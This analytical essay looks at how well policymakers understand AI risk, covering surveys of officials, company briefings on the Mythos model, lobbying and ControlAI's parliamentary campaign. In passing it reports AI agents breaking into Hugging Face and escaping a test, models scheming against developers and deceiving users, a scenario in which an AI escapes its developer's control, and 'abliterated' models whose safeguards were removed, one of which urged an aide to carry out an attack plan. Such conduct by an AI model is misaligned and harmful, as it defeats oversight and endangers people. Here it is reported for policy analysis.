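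These respondents have worked inside the government, so they should know whether their own agency can test an AI model. But the question assumed a gap in understanding, so anyone who thought the community understood AI well could only skip it or object. The researchers used AI to help find common themes, then read the answers themselves. They report "near-universal agreement" that the community underestimates the pace of AI progress, but don't say how many people wrote this. Specialists in most fields also think their bosses know too little about the field, and they are sometimes right.

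Officials who lack expertise may overestimate AI rather than underestimate it. Some respondents complained that vendors promise everything while their models fail badly at security work. Another thought leaders overestimated current AI and underestimated how hard it is to fit into military equipment. A general who relies on a sales presentation could easily buy a system that doesn't work and overlook a danger the vendor didn't mention.

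### Legislators and their staff

The best samples of elected officials are old and come from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) analyses surveys of 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys American officials, drew random samples from counties, towns and townships with over 1,000 residents.

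Opinion changed quickly between survey rounds. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Each round had different respondents, so some of the change might reflect who answered. But the 2023 round had slightly more Republicans, which would have lowered support for regulation, so the party mix can't explain the rise in that support.

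Across both rounds, just over half of these officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 30% did. About 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Local officials who expect to spend those years on roads and property taxes have little reason to study AI, but their opinions of regulation can still change, perhaps because they have tried a chatbot or read the news.

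State legislators were concerned about AI even before ChatGPT. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey in which 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately. Asked to choose whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy enough to address, 73% chose major concern. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. However, the survey was emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and only 129 offices replied, or about 2%. The question about social and ethical risks also didn't mention losing control of AI.

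A more recent poll of Ohio legislators suggests a more relaxed mood. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March survey in which most respondents used AI in their work. Just 10% thought of AI mainly as a cause of job losses, and 3% thought people should avoid it. Federal regulation had the support of 73% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans, while 8% of Republicans wanted no regulation. Only 40 legislators replied, and the published percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so that 8% was probably two people. The poll asked six questions about AI use and policy, and none of the published results concerns catastrophic risk.

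Recent surveys of Congress are even less informative about views on AI risk. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of congressional aides who answered a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI, with almost no difference between the parties. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covered the same survey in February. In April, 11% of respondents to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, while 43% expected a law to protect children online. Aides could doubt that Congress would pass anything regardless of how dangerous they thought AI was.

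People who advise Congress also describe a lack of knowledge there. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no further direction. His account shows that some legislators want to act on AI before deciding what the problem is, though he can't tell how common this is because he hears mostly from people who need help.

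A policymaker's interest in AI may not extend to the risk of losing control of it. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a House subcommittee roundtable at which Representative Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy demand and its use in the war with Iran. A survey that asked members only whether AI concerned them would group her with a colleague who feared human extinction.

### Global leaders

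The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, asks people in government, business and academia to assess 33 global risks. More than 1,300 people responded for its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026. Their ranking of "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" depended heavily on how far ahead they were looking.

| Time horizon | Adverse outcomes of AI | Misinformation and disinformation | Top risk |
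|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8th | 5th | Geoeconomic confrontation |
| Two years, to 2028 | 30th | 2nd | Geoeconomic confrontation |
| Ten years, to 2036 | 5th | 4th | Extreme weather |

AI's rank changes from eighth biggest risk for 2026 to almost the smallest over two years and fifth biggest over ten, partly because the rankings use different measures. For 2026, respondents each chose one top risk, and 4% of them, or roughly 50 people, chose AI, which was enough to put it eighth. The rankings for 2028 and 2036 use average severity scores. A small group of very worried people can push AI up a list of first choices, but has much less effect on an average.

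The rankings of 30th and fifth use the same measure, and no other risk rose as many places. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either considered AI's dangers fairly distant or counted them under other headings, such as armed conflict and misinformation. For example, a leader who fears fake videos made with AI might reasonably rate misinformation highly instead. Both explanations are plausible. Leaders who consider the danger distant may put off acting on it, while those who count it as misinformation may already be spending money on it.

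The World Economic Forum's rankings only partly support its press release's claim that "AI anxiety soars". AI entered the top ten for 2026, but its ten-year rank rose by only one place from the previous report, and its two-year rank of 30th does not suggest panic. The rankings also combine the views of officials, executives and academics, so they describe a wider group than those who hold political power.

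### The gaps in the evidence

Together, these surveys cover very little of what we would need to know about elites. The table shows the closest each survey comes to measuring awareness, estimated risk and priority.

| Group | Awareness | Estimated risk | Priority given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security professionals, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy | Median 33% chance of AI outside human control within ten years | No figure |
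| Local US officials, 2022 and 2023 (Hatz and colleagues) | 30% felt adequately informed | No probability; 55% expected negative long-term effects in 2023 | No figure |
| US state legislators, 2021–22 (Jacobson and colleagues) | Self-reported knowledge only | No probability; 73% called social and ethical risks a major concern | No ranking; 65% would start regulating now |
| Ohio legislators, March 2026 (Axios) | No figure; most used AI at work | No figure | No figure |
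| US congressional aides, early 2026 (HillFaith) | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Global leaders and experts, January 2026 (World Economic Forum) | No figure | No probability; severity ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten | 4% chose AI as the top risk for 2026 |

Only the security professionals gave a probability, and they are the group whose selection most favoured people interested in AI. None of the figures in the awareness column comes from a test of knowledge, so they are weak evidence of what people know. Someone who has worked on AI contracts for years, or a legislator who drafts speeches with a chatbot, may not know the argument that humans could lose control of AI. No row of the table isolates ministers or legislators outside the United States, though the campaign group ControlAI has its own estimate of how familiar UK parliamentarians are with AI.

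### Unaware or unconvinced?

A survey of probabilities alone doesn't show how much policymakers know about AI risk. Suppose two ministers each put the chance of losing control of AI at 1%. One has never thought about it and gave a small number to be polite, while the other has read the incident reports and believes that companies will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A third minister, who says 50% because of a film she saw, might be mistaken for the best informed.

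A better survey would first ask officials to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off, or to pick the correct explanation from several. They could do this without believing that it would happen. Researchers could then ask how likely they think it is and what evidence would change their estimate. If low estimates came mostly from officials who couldn't explain the argument, unawareness would be a plausible cause. Researchers could test this by giving the explanation to a random half of those officials and comparing the two groups' estimates.

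Nobody has run this test on the groups in the table, but the existing evidence suggests that both problems are real. Local officials said they were poorly informed, and security professionals said the same of their superiors. Yet the security professionals, who had far more reason to know the arguments, disagreed widely among themselves. Among them, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and 39% were sceptical. Some did not think AGI was a useful idea for policy, and a few thought leaders already paid too much attention to risk. Teaching every official what these respondents know would therefore probably not make them agree on the odds.

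Different kinds of expertise may also lead people to different conclusions. About 70% of the 25 weapons specialists who answered IST's questions on biology thought AI was already raising the risk of biological weapons development or would do so within three years. According to Mauro, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that she found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. With only 25 specialists, each person counts for four percentage points. But if the difference is real, it would be a mistake to call either group unaware.

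Two officials who agree that the risk of catastrophe is 5% could still want opposite policies, because they may differ on how much risk is acceptable. Among IST's respondents, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more in return for the benefits of leading in AI, while 35% would accept only a risk below 1%.

In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 87% of respondents agreed that AI can work out sensitive information from public data, but only 6% put this among their top three threats. IST suggests that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain the low figure. But respondents could choose only three threats, and someone who fully understood the danger might still rank biological weapons above it.

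Informed people can also agree on a rule while disagreeing about the risk. Some 96% of IST's respondents said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate into a conflict between states. An official who puts the chance of losing control at 15% and one who puts it at 75% can both support those limits.

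## Through which channels does information about AI risk reach governments?

Security professionals complain that the US government depends on AI companies to learn what their models can do, and events in spring 2026 support this complaint. In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By mid-May, the company had briefed agency technology chiefs, congressional staff and members of the House.

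A finding like this passes through several people before a lawmaker hears it. Anthropic's testers had to notice the ability, and its managers had to decide whom to tell and how much. On 13 May, two employees led a closed briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. One came from the team that probes the company's models for dangerous abilities, and the other from its national security policy team. Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, couldn't attend, so her staff planned to summarize for her what the company said about its own tests.

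Important details can be lost on the way to governments even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a model finds a flaw only after its testers give it a strong hint. A briefer who is short of time might leave out the hint, and an aide taking notes could not tell that anything was missing.

### Company briefings

Companies can reach the top of a government quickly. About a week before the Mythos announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about AI security, according to a CNBC report copied by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). By 17 April the White House chief of staff was planning to meet Anthropic's chief executive (Boak and O'Brien, 2026).

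A little later, on 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). They discussed their new models, the danger to critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week. Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Members of the House committee were briefed on 13 May, about five weeks after the announcement, and watched Mythos look for software flaws.

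Both companies had an interest beyond public safety, because they were trying to get their models into federal agencies. The Department of Defense had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted using Claude in ways the Pentagon wanted. After the May briefing, a committee aide told CyberScoop that agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models so that they could find flaws before an enemy did. The aide may well be right, but a company offering such a model would also want the committee to reach that conclusion.

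A second person at the meeting said members had concentrated on keeping America's lead in computing power and had also asked whether the government was using Mythos. The discussion of a dangerous ability had turned, at least partly, to how the government could get it. Outsiders can't tell whether the briefers encouraged this shift, because the meeting was closed. The April sessions were classified as well, which protects details that a hacker could use but stops independent researchers from correcting what officials hear.

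### What companies can leave out

Most of the relevant knowledge stays inside AI companies unless they choose to share it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company may hide a new ability from its competitors, or keep quiet about an incident that would hurt its reputation. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects voluntary sharing to get harder as companies have more to lose from openness. It also notes that companies lack the government's expertise in national security, so they may not recognise which of their findings matter most.

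OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but that incident had an outside victim who knew something had happened. If agents misbehaved only on their developer's own computers, the government might never find out.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) connects this dependence with regulatory capture, in which special interests shape what the state does. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, and most AI experts work for the companies those policymakers might regulate. Capture can happen without bad faith. An engineer who sincerely believes her employer's safeguards work will give a reassuring briefing, and she may be the only person in the room who has studied them.

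### Testing institutes and intelligence agencies

Governments can reduce this dependence by running their own tests. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. In 2024 CAISI, which then had another name, and the British institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release. They published their findings in November. They could test the model before customers used it only because Anthropic gave them access.

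In some fields the government knows more than the companies. CSET says the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers. A company can't easily judge whether its chatbot has revealed a weapons secret, because the information it would need to check is classified.

Test results still have to reach the right official. CSET and CNAS both want more money for CAISI, and CNAS wants it to lead the government's work on AI risk. In May 2026, though, agencies were fighting over who should test models. The National Security Agency was using Mythos, while the agency that protects civilian networks reportedly wasn't. What senior officials knew about the model probably depended on which agency they worked for. Testing bodies also have their own interests, since they compete for budgets and may hesitate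 to annoy companies that could withdraw access.

Intelligence agencies can also find out what foreign governments and terrorists are doing with AI. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies not to get advanced models early. However, their assessments can be slow, and AI models can improve a great deal in a year. In November 2025 the House passed a bill by Representative August Pfluger that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI once a year, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

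Intelligence agencies may also refuse to share a finding that would expose a source. CSET adds that a government might want to stay vague about what the best models can do, at least until it has prepared a response. Because intelligence agencies exist to watch adversaries, they are probably better placed to notice Chinese theft of an American model than an American company losing control of one.

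### A demonstration and a written report

The day before the April company briefings, House lawmakers typed questions into AI models that had no safeguards. Researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) ran the session, according to a Politico account reproduced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). NCITE is based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and receives funding from the Department of Homeland Security.

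Some of its models were "abliterated", meaning someone had disabled the mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Pfluger called the session "very scary". Politico reported that the event was for all House lawmakers, but NCITE (2026) later described the audience as the 33-member committee, so it's unclear how many people had the chance to see it.

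NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations. One congressional aide asked a chatbot for an attack plan, then typed, "Should I do this?" The chatbot told the aide to go ahead. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said that typing in a planned attack and seeing the response was "irreplaceable" for a member of Congress, compared with a briefing or a piece of paper.

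Demonstrations are a good way to give lawmakers some kinds of information. Representative Don Bacon didn't know that abliterated models existed until he saw one. A lawmaker who tries the software learns at once that it is fast, follows instructions and is easy to use. A page of statistics could state the same facts, but the lawmaker might not read it.

The demonstration was much worse at showing how dangerous the models were. Few members of Congress can tell a workable bomb recipe from a useless one, or know how much of it was already available through a search engine. They also couldn't see how many extremists had tried such models, or whether the models had helped. A written report can address all these questions. Pfluger had requested one in March, when he asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to review how AI had changed what violent extremists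 could do. The GAO agreed, but said it was waiting for staff to finish other work, according to MeriTalk.

NCITE also had written evidence that a few minutes of using a model couldn't provide. Its researchers gave two models the same request for a plan to attack that summer's America 250 celebrations. The model with safeguards refused, while an "abliterated" model, which had its safeguards removed, gave step-by-step instructions. By NCITE's count, there were no abliterated models in 2023 and over 5,000 by September 2026.

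Members could also draw the wrong lesson about policy. Pfluger reasonably told reporters that AI needed guardrails, but he had just watched models whose guardrails somebody had removed. Stricter rules for ChatGPT would not affect a model that people had already downloaded and altered, which a report can explain. The demonstration also didn't show loss of control, since every model did what its user asked.

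NCITE doesn't sell AI models, so its interests differ from Anthropic's. But it studies terrorism under a ten-year agreement with the department, and it benefits when lawmakers take terrorists' use of AI seriously.

### Hearings and roundtables

A House Oversight subcommittee held its own roundtable that spring, with company executives, academics and policy specialists. Members chose the questions, so no single company could control the subject. The disadvantage was that their questions were spread across many topics. The Associated Press reported that one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about AI refusing on moral grounds to let the military use lethal force. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how districts could attract AI firms.

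Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he also urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Atkinson was giving his own opinion, and a member of Congress who remembered only that sentence would not know how widely AI researchers disagree about the danger.

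Whoever invites the speakers largely decides which views members hear. Outsiders can see who spoke at a public hearing and challenge what they said. At a private roundtable, members may feel freer to ask basic questions, and a company may say more than it would in public. Garbarino has held a series of private roundtables with technology executives, and the Senate held closed forums on AI in 2023. Public hearings take longer to arrange. When Anthropic's staff briefed the Homeland Security Committee in May, the chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee was still planning a hearing on Mythos.

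### Think tanks, fellows and books

Think tanks can look further ahead because they don't have to wait for a company to release something. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it. Before losing control, the developer runs tests showing that the system can find flaws in the software that contains it. The paper came out about two years before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

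They then asked, step by step, how the government would detect the danger and who would respond. They found gaps and proposed regular interviews with AI developers, inspectors based inside companies, and emergency drills. A drill can reveal a problem that a report would miss, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the company. CSET notes that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings together agencies and companies, has already run tabletop exercises in which participants talk through an imagined AI cyberattack.

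However, scenario writers choose what goes wrong. Wasil and colleagues list their assumptions, including that AI could greatly accelerate its own development, and say the threats would be considerably less likely if all of these were false. An official who spends a day on an exercise about a rogue AI may remember the scenario better than the assumptions behind it.

Fellows bring expertise into policymakers' offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Arranging a placement takes time, but a fellow already in the office can explain a new incident to her boss on the day it happens and decide which of that morning's reports he should see.

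Personal reading bypasses most of these gatekeepers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, persuaded Representative Greg Casar to take existential risk seriously. Mowshowitz, who shares much of the pair's concern, also quotes Soares's account of a meeting with one representative in Washington, where about six members dropped in with questions such as "How much time do we have?" Soares had a clear interest in what those members concluded, as did nearly everyone else who informed Congress that year. Campaign groups such as ControlAI also seek out lawmakers.

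### Lobbying as a subsidy

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, though people often think of lobbying as a way to buy votes or change minds. A legislator and her staff don't have time to pursue every cause she believes in, so lobbyists give her policy information, political intelligence and labour for the causes they share. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, in which a donor adds money to whatever the recipient spends on an approved purpose.

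Suppose an aide has ten hours a week for AI. Her boss cares equally about two bills, one to help companies build data centres and one to make them report AI incidents. A company offers to match every hour she spends on the first bill with an hour of its lawyers' time. If she still splits her week evenly, the data centre bill gets ten hours of work and the incident bill gets five. She may then move more of her own time to the data centre bill because each hour there produces twice as much work, even though the company has changed nobody's opinion.

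The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig took up this idea. In Matt Yglesias's summary of his argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators arrive with several passions and drift towards the ones that moneyed interests also support. Lessig considers the political process corrupted even though nobody has taken a bribe.

Hall and Miler extended the theory to the oversight of government agencies. Challenging an agency takes a lot of work for little reward, so lobbyists help legislators who are inclined to do it. An AI company unhappy with how an agency tested its model could likewise supply a sympathetic legislator with technical questions.

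If companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the theory predicts that their help will be most valuable on subjects where offices have no other source. It also predicts that companies will offer help freely for bills they like, but will have little reason to help with a bill that would force them to reveal more. The shortage of knowledge could therefore last, because the bills that might end it would attract the least help. Offices with their own technical staff should be less affected.

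Nobody has tested this theory on AI. Federal filings show which subjects a company raised and which parts of government it contacted, but not which legislators it helped. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), for example, reports only that Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers, the White House and the Department of Commerce. The theory may also fit AI less well than older issues, because many of the people briefed on Mythos probably had no settled view of it. Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists try to change legislators' preferences only under fairly uncommon conditions, but these briefers could have been forming opinions as well as assisting allies.

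### The dispute over influence

Philanthropists can also subsidise legislators, and critics say they have. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, whose main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has long been worried about AI catastrophe. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from present harms and from rules that would restrain the industry.

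Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that its programme does not pursue particular policies and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Founders Pledge recommends the programme to donors, and its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* notes that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Donors would consider that a success, though Stretton might see it as influence that continues after the fellowship ends.

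POGO is just as concerned about corporate lobbying. It calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, spent $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, a record quarter for each. Their filings total $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Older technology companies have spent at that level for years. Microsoft, for example, has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

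Other figures cover much more than these three companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted all the fees that Washington lobbyists earned from AI work. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) gave a total for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk. Both sides also pay for election campaigns through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

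| Amount | Period | What it paid for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost $130 million | 2025 | Lobbyists' fees for all work related to AI | Bloomberg Government |
| $5.79 million | July–September 2026 | Federal lobbying by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, from their filings | Infobae |
| Over $330 million | All years to October 2023 | Open Philanthropy's work to prevent harm from future AI | Matsakis |
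| Up to $125 million, planned | 2026 elections | Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation | Los Angeles Times |
| $50 million, fundraising goal | 2026 elections | Public First, which favours stricter oversight | Los Angeles Times |

The $330 million and the $130 million are hard to compare because the first covers several years and isn't limited to Washington, while the second covers one year in Washington alone. Much of the $130 million also concerned subjects such as copyright and data centres, and neither figure shows how much anyone spent on telling officials about catastrophic risk. The numbers of people are equally hard to compare. Six large companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). They far outnumber the dozen or so fellows, but many of them work on tax or competition law, and fellows work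 inside the offices they advise.

Campaign money can also influence politics without informing anyone about AI. Leading the Future planned to run advertisements about the economy and immigration that might never mention AI. It has received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Critics say the Brockmans' donation contradicts OpenAI's public calls for safety rules. OpenAI says the couple gave the money personally, and Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework for AI. Brockman has written that supporting AI doesn't mean opposing regulation.

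AI companies and philanthropists worried about AI risk don't always fund opposing sides. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, which favors regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation, according to Infobae. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI.

*INVESTIGATION*, from the Stanford Review, goes further than the critics of 2023. The student newspaper, which is hostile to the philanthropists' network, alleges that connected groups exploited the Hugging Face break-in to win support for slowing AI down. It also notes that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, had both taken donations from Anthropic. Officials should know about the many shared funders and past employers the article documents. For example,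 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provides most of the money for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose surveys of experts and officials inform this debate. But people who share a worry often share donors, so these links don't prove that anyone planned the campaign, let alone that the worry is mistaken.

Mowshowitz disputes the related charge that AI companies promote fear as marketing or to capture their regulators. He argues that if they did, they wouldn't discourage current employees from talking about existential risk. This is decent evidence that the companies aren't simply using fear as marketing. But a company could discourage its staff from talking freely about the risk and still prefer that officials hear about it from its own briefers.

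Critics of philanthropy-funded fellows and critics of corporate influence have both identified a real problem, but reliance on companies seems harder to fix. A congressional office that distrusts a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy can hire someone else who has read the same published research. To check Anthropic's account of an unreleased model, it needs a government tester with access to that model, and in spring 2026 most of Congress had to rely on the company's account.

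## Do briefings change what lawmakers believe and do?

After a briefing on AI risk, a lawmaker may know more about the danger, believe in it more strongly, say so in public, or act on it in the legislature. These outcomes don't always occur together. An MP can sign a statement to please a colleague without believing it, or be convinced by a briefing but never mention the subject. Most researchers measure only one or two of these outcomes, and campaigners mostly count public statements because they are the easiest to see.

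### How ControlAI briefs parliamentarians

The best-documented briefings are by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to stop anyone developing superintelligence. It began approaching UK parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains that she first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI. This was slow, so she also wrote to others who had shown no interest, and kept writing until they replied.

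Her briefings last about 45 minutes. She introduces extinction risk with a 2023 statement that called it a global priority, and shows the list of people who signed it, including the heads of the biggest AI companies. She then explains that developers train AI models instead of writing them line by line, so nobody fully understands how they work. She cites tests in which models schemed against their developers to help make the danger concrete. She asks the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's own statement and suggest a colleague who might be interested.

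She presents real evidence, but she selects it as an advocate. A parliamentarian who reads the list of worried signatories may not learn how many AI researchers think such a disaster is very unlikely.

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. One thought a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others were surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. A briefing could easily correct that last misconception. But García Martínez didn't test anyone's knowledge before or after, and her estimate is an impression of how familiar they were with AI in general, not with the arguments about its dangers.

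She is also wary of compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time. She looks for actions instead, above all support for the statement.

#### What supporters sign

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise to introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems.

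Supporters of the statement therefore don't have to say that they expect extinction, only that eminent people have warned of it. A Labour MP might sign mainly because she wants her government to keep its word. The statement doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence, though ControlAI now argues for one, so not all its supporters would vote for a ban.

By February 2026, over 100 parliamentarians had put their names to wording that included "extinction", according to García Martínez (2026) in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Staffers and MPs who saw the wording early on had predicted that nobody would sign it.

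### Supporters per briefing

In her first report, one in three of the more than 70 parliamentarians she had briefed, or about 23, supported the campaign. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. Dividing 100 supporters by 126 parliamentarians suggests a success rate of 79%, which would be surprisingly high for a stranger with an alarming message.

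The changes between the two reports show why that figure is wrong. García Martínez briefed about 56 more parliamentarians, but the campaign gained about 77 more supporters. Even if all 56 had signed, about 20 supporters must have come from elsewhere. Some probably signed after an earlier briefing, and some never had a meeting. Her colleagues may also have held briefings without her.

An evaluation by lgonza (2026) and a co-author, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a better figure, a conversion rate of 48.5%, which leaves out people who signed by email or before their meeting began. They report 125 supporters by 5 May 2026 and over 160 meetings. If the rate applied to all 160 meetings, about 78 supporters signed after a meeting and the other 47 signed without one. The 47 could be an underestimate, because the 160 may include follow-up meetings and meetings with staff.

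ControlAI's own report on its results (Andrea, 2026) also says that about one in two UK lawmakers support the campaign after a briefing. The report's totals, over 110 UK supporters and over 200 parliamentarians briefed, do not confirm this rate even though their ratio is 55%, because the 200 appear to include parliamentarians in other countries.

#### Who accepts a meeting?

Even if the 48.5% figure is correct, it does not measure how many people the briefings persuaded. Parliamentarians who agree to a 45-minute briefing on superintelligence are probably more curious or more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. Some of those who signed after a meeting might have signed anyway if ControlAI had only sent them the statement. Briefings might also have their biggest effect on people who would never agree to attend one.

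The increase from one in three to one in two is hard to interpret for the same reason. García Martínez may have become better at explaining the danger, but supporters also began introducing her to their colleagues, and people who meet her through a friend are likely to be easier to persuade.

#### Was the campaign unusually fast?

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and cheapest. The evaluation isn't independent, because both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose this and publish enough figures for readers to check their conclusion.

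The result depends on which supporters we count. Of ControlAI's 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs. The table compares ControlAI's campaign with campaigns for a climate and nature bill (Zero Hour), a referendum on the European Union (People's Pledge) and a climate law (the Big Ask).

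| Campaign | Supporters and duration, from lgonza | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians in 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers in 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs in about a year | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

Among MPs, who have more power than peers, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. García Martínez says her first briefings were in September 2024, three months before the evaluation's starting point. Counting from then would make ControlAI slower still.

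However, the other campaigns had big advantages. Before the People's Pledge began, polls showed that 61% of the public wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, which asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and an issue that few MPs had heard of. Reaching 125 supporters from that starting point is impressive, but comparing recruitment speeds can't show how many of those supporters changed their minds.

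### Did support begin to spread by itself?

ControlAI wants the danger of superintelligence to become common knowledge, meaning that people know about it, know that others know about it, and so on. Private briefings can't achieve this alone. Fifty MPs could each leave a meeting worried and still stay silent, because each assumes that the other 649 would think her eccentric. A public list of names lets each of them see that others are worried too.

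Suppose five MPs are equally worried about AI and are deciding whether to sign up to a campaign. The first will sign alone, the second will sign once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All five end up signing. But if the second MP is a little more cautious and waits for two colleagues, only the first signs. The number of supporters changes even though the MPs hold the same beliefs about AI in both cases.

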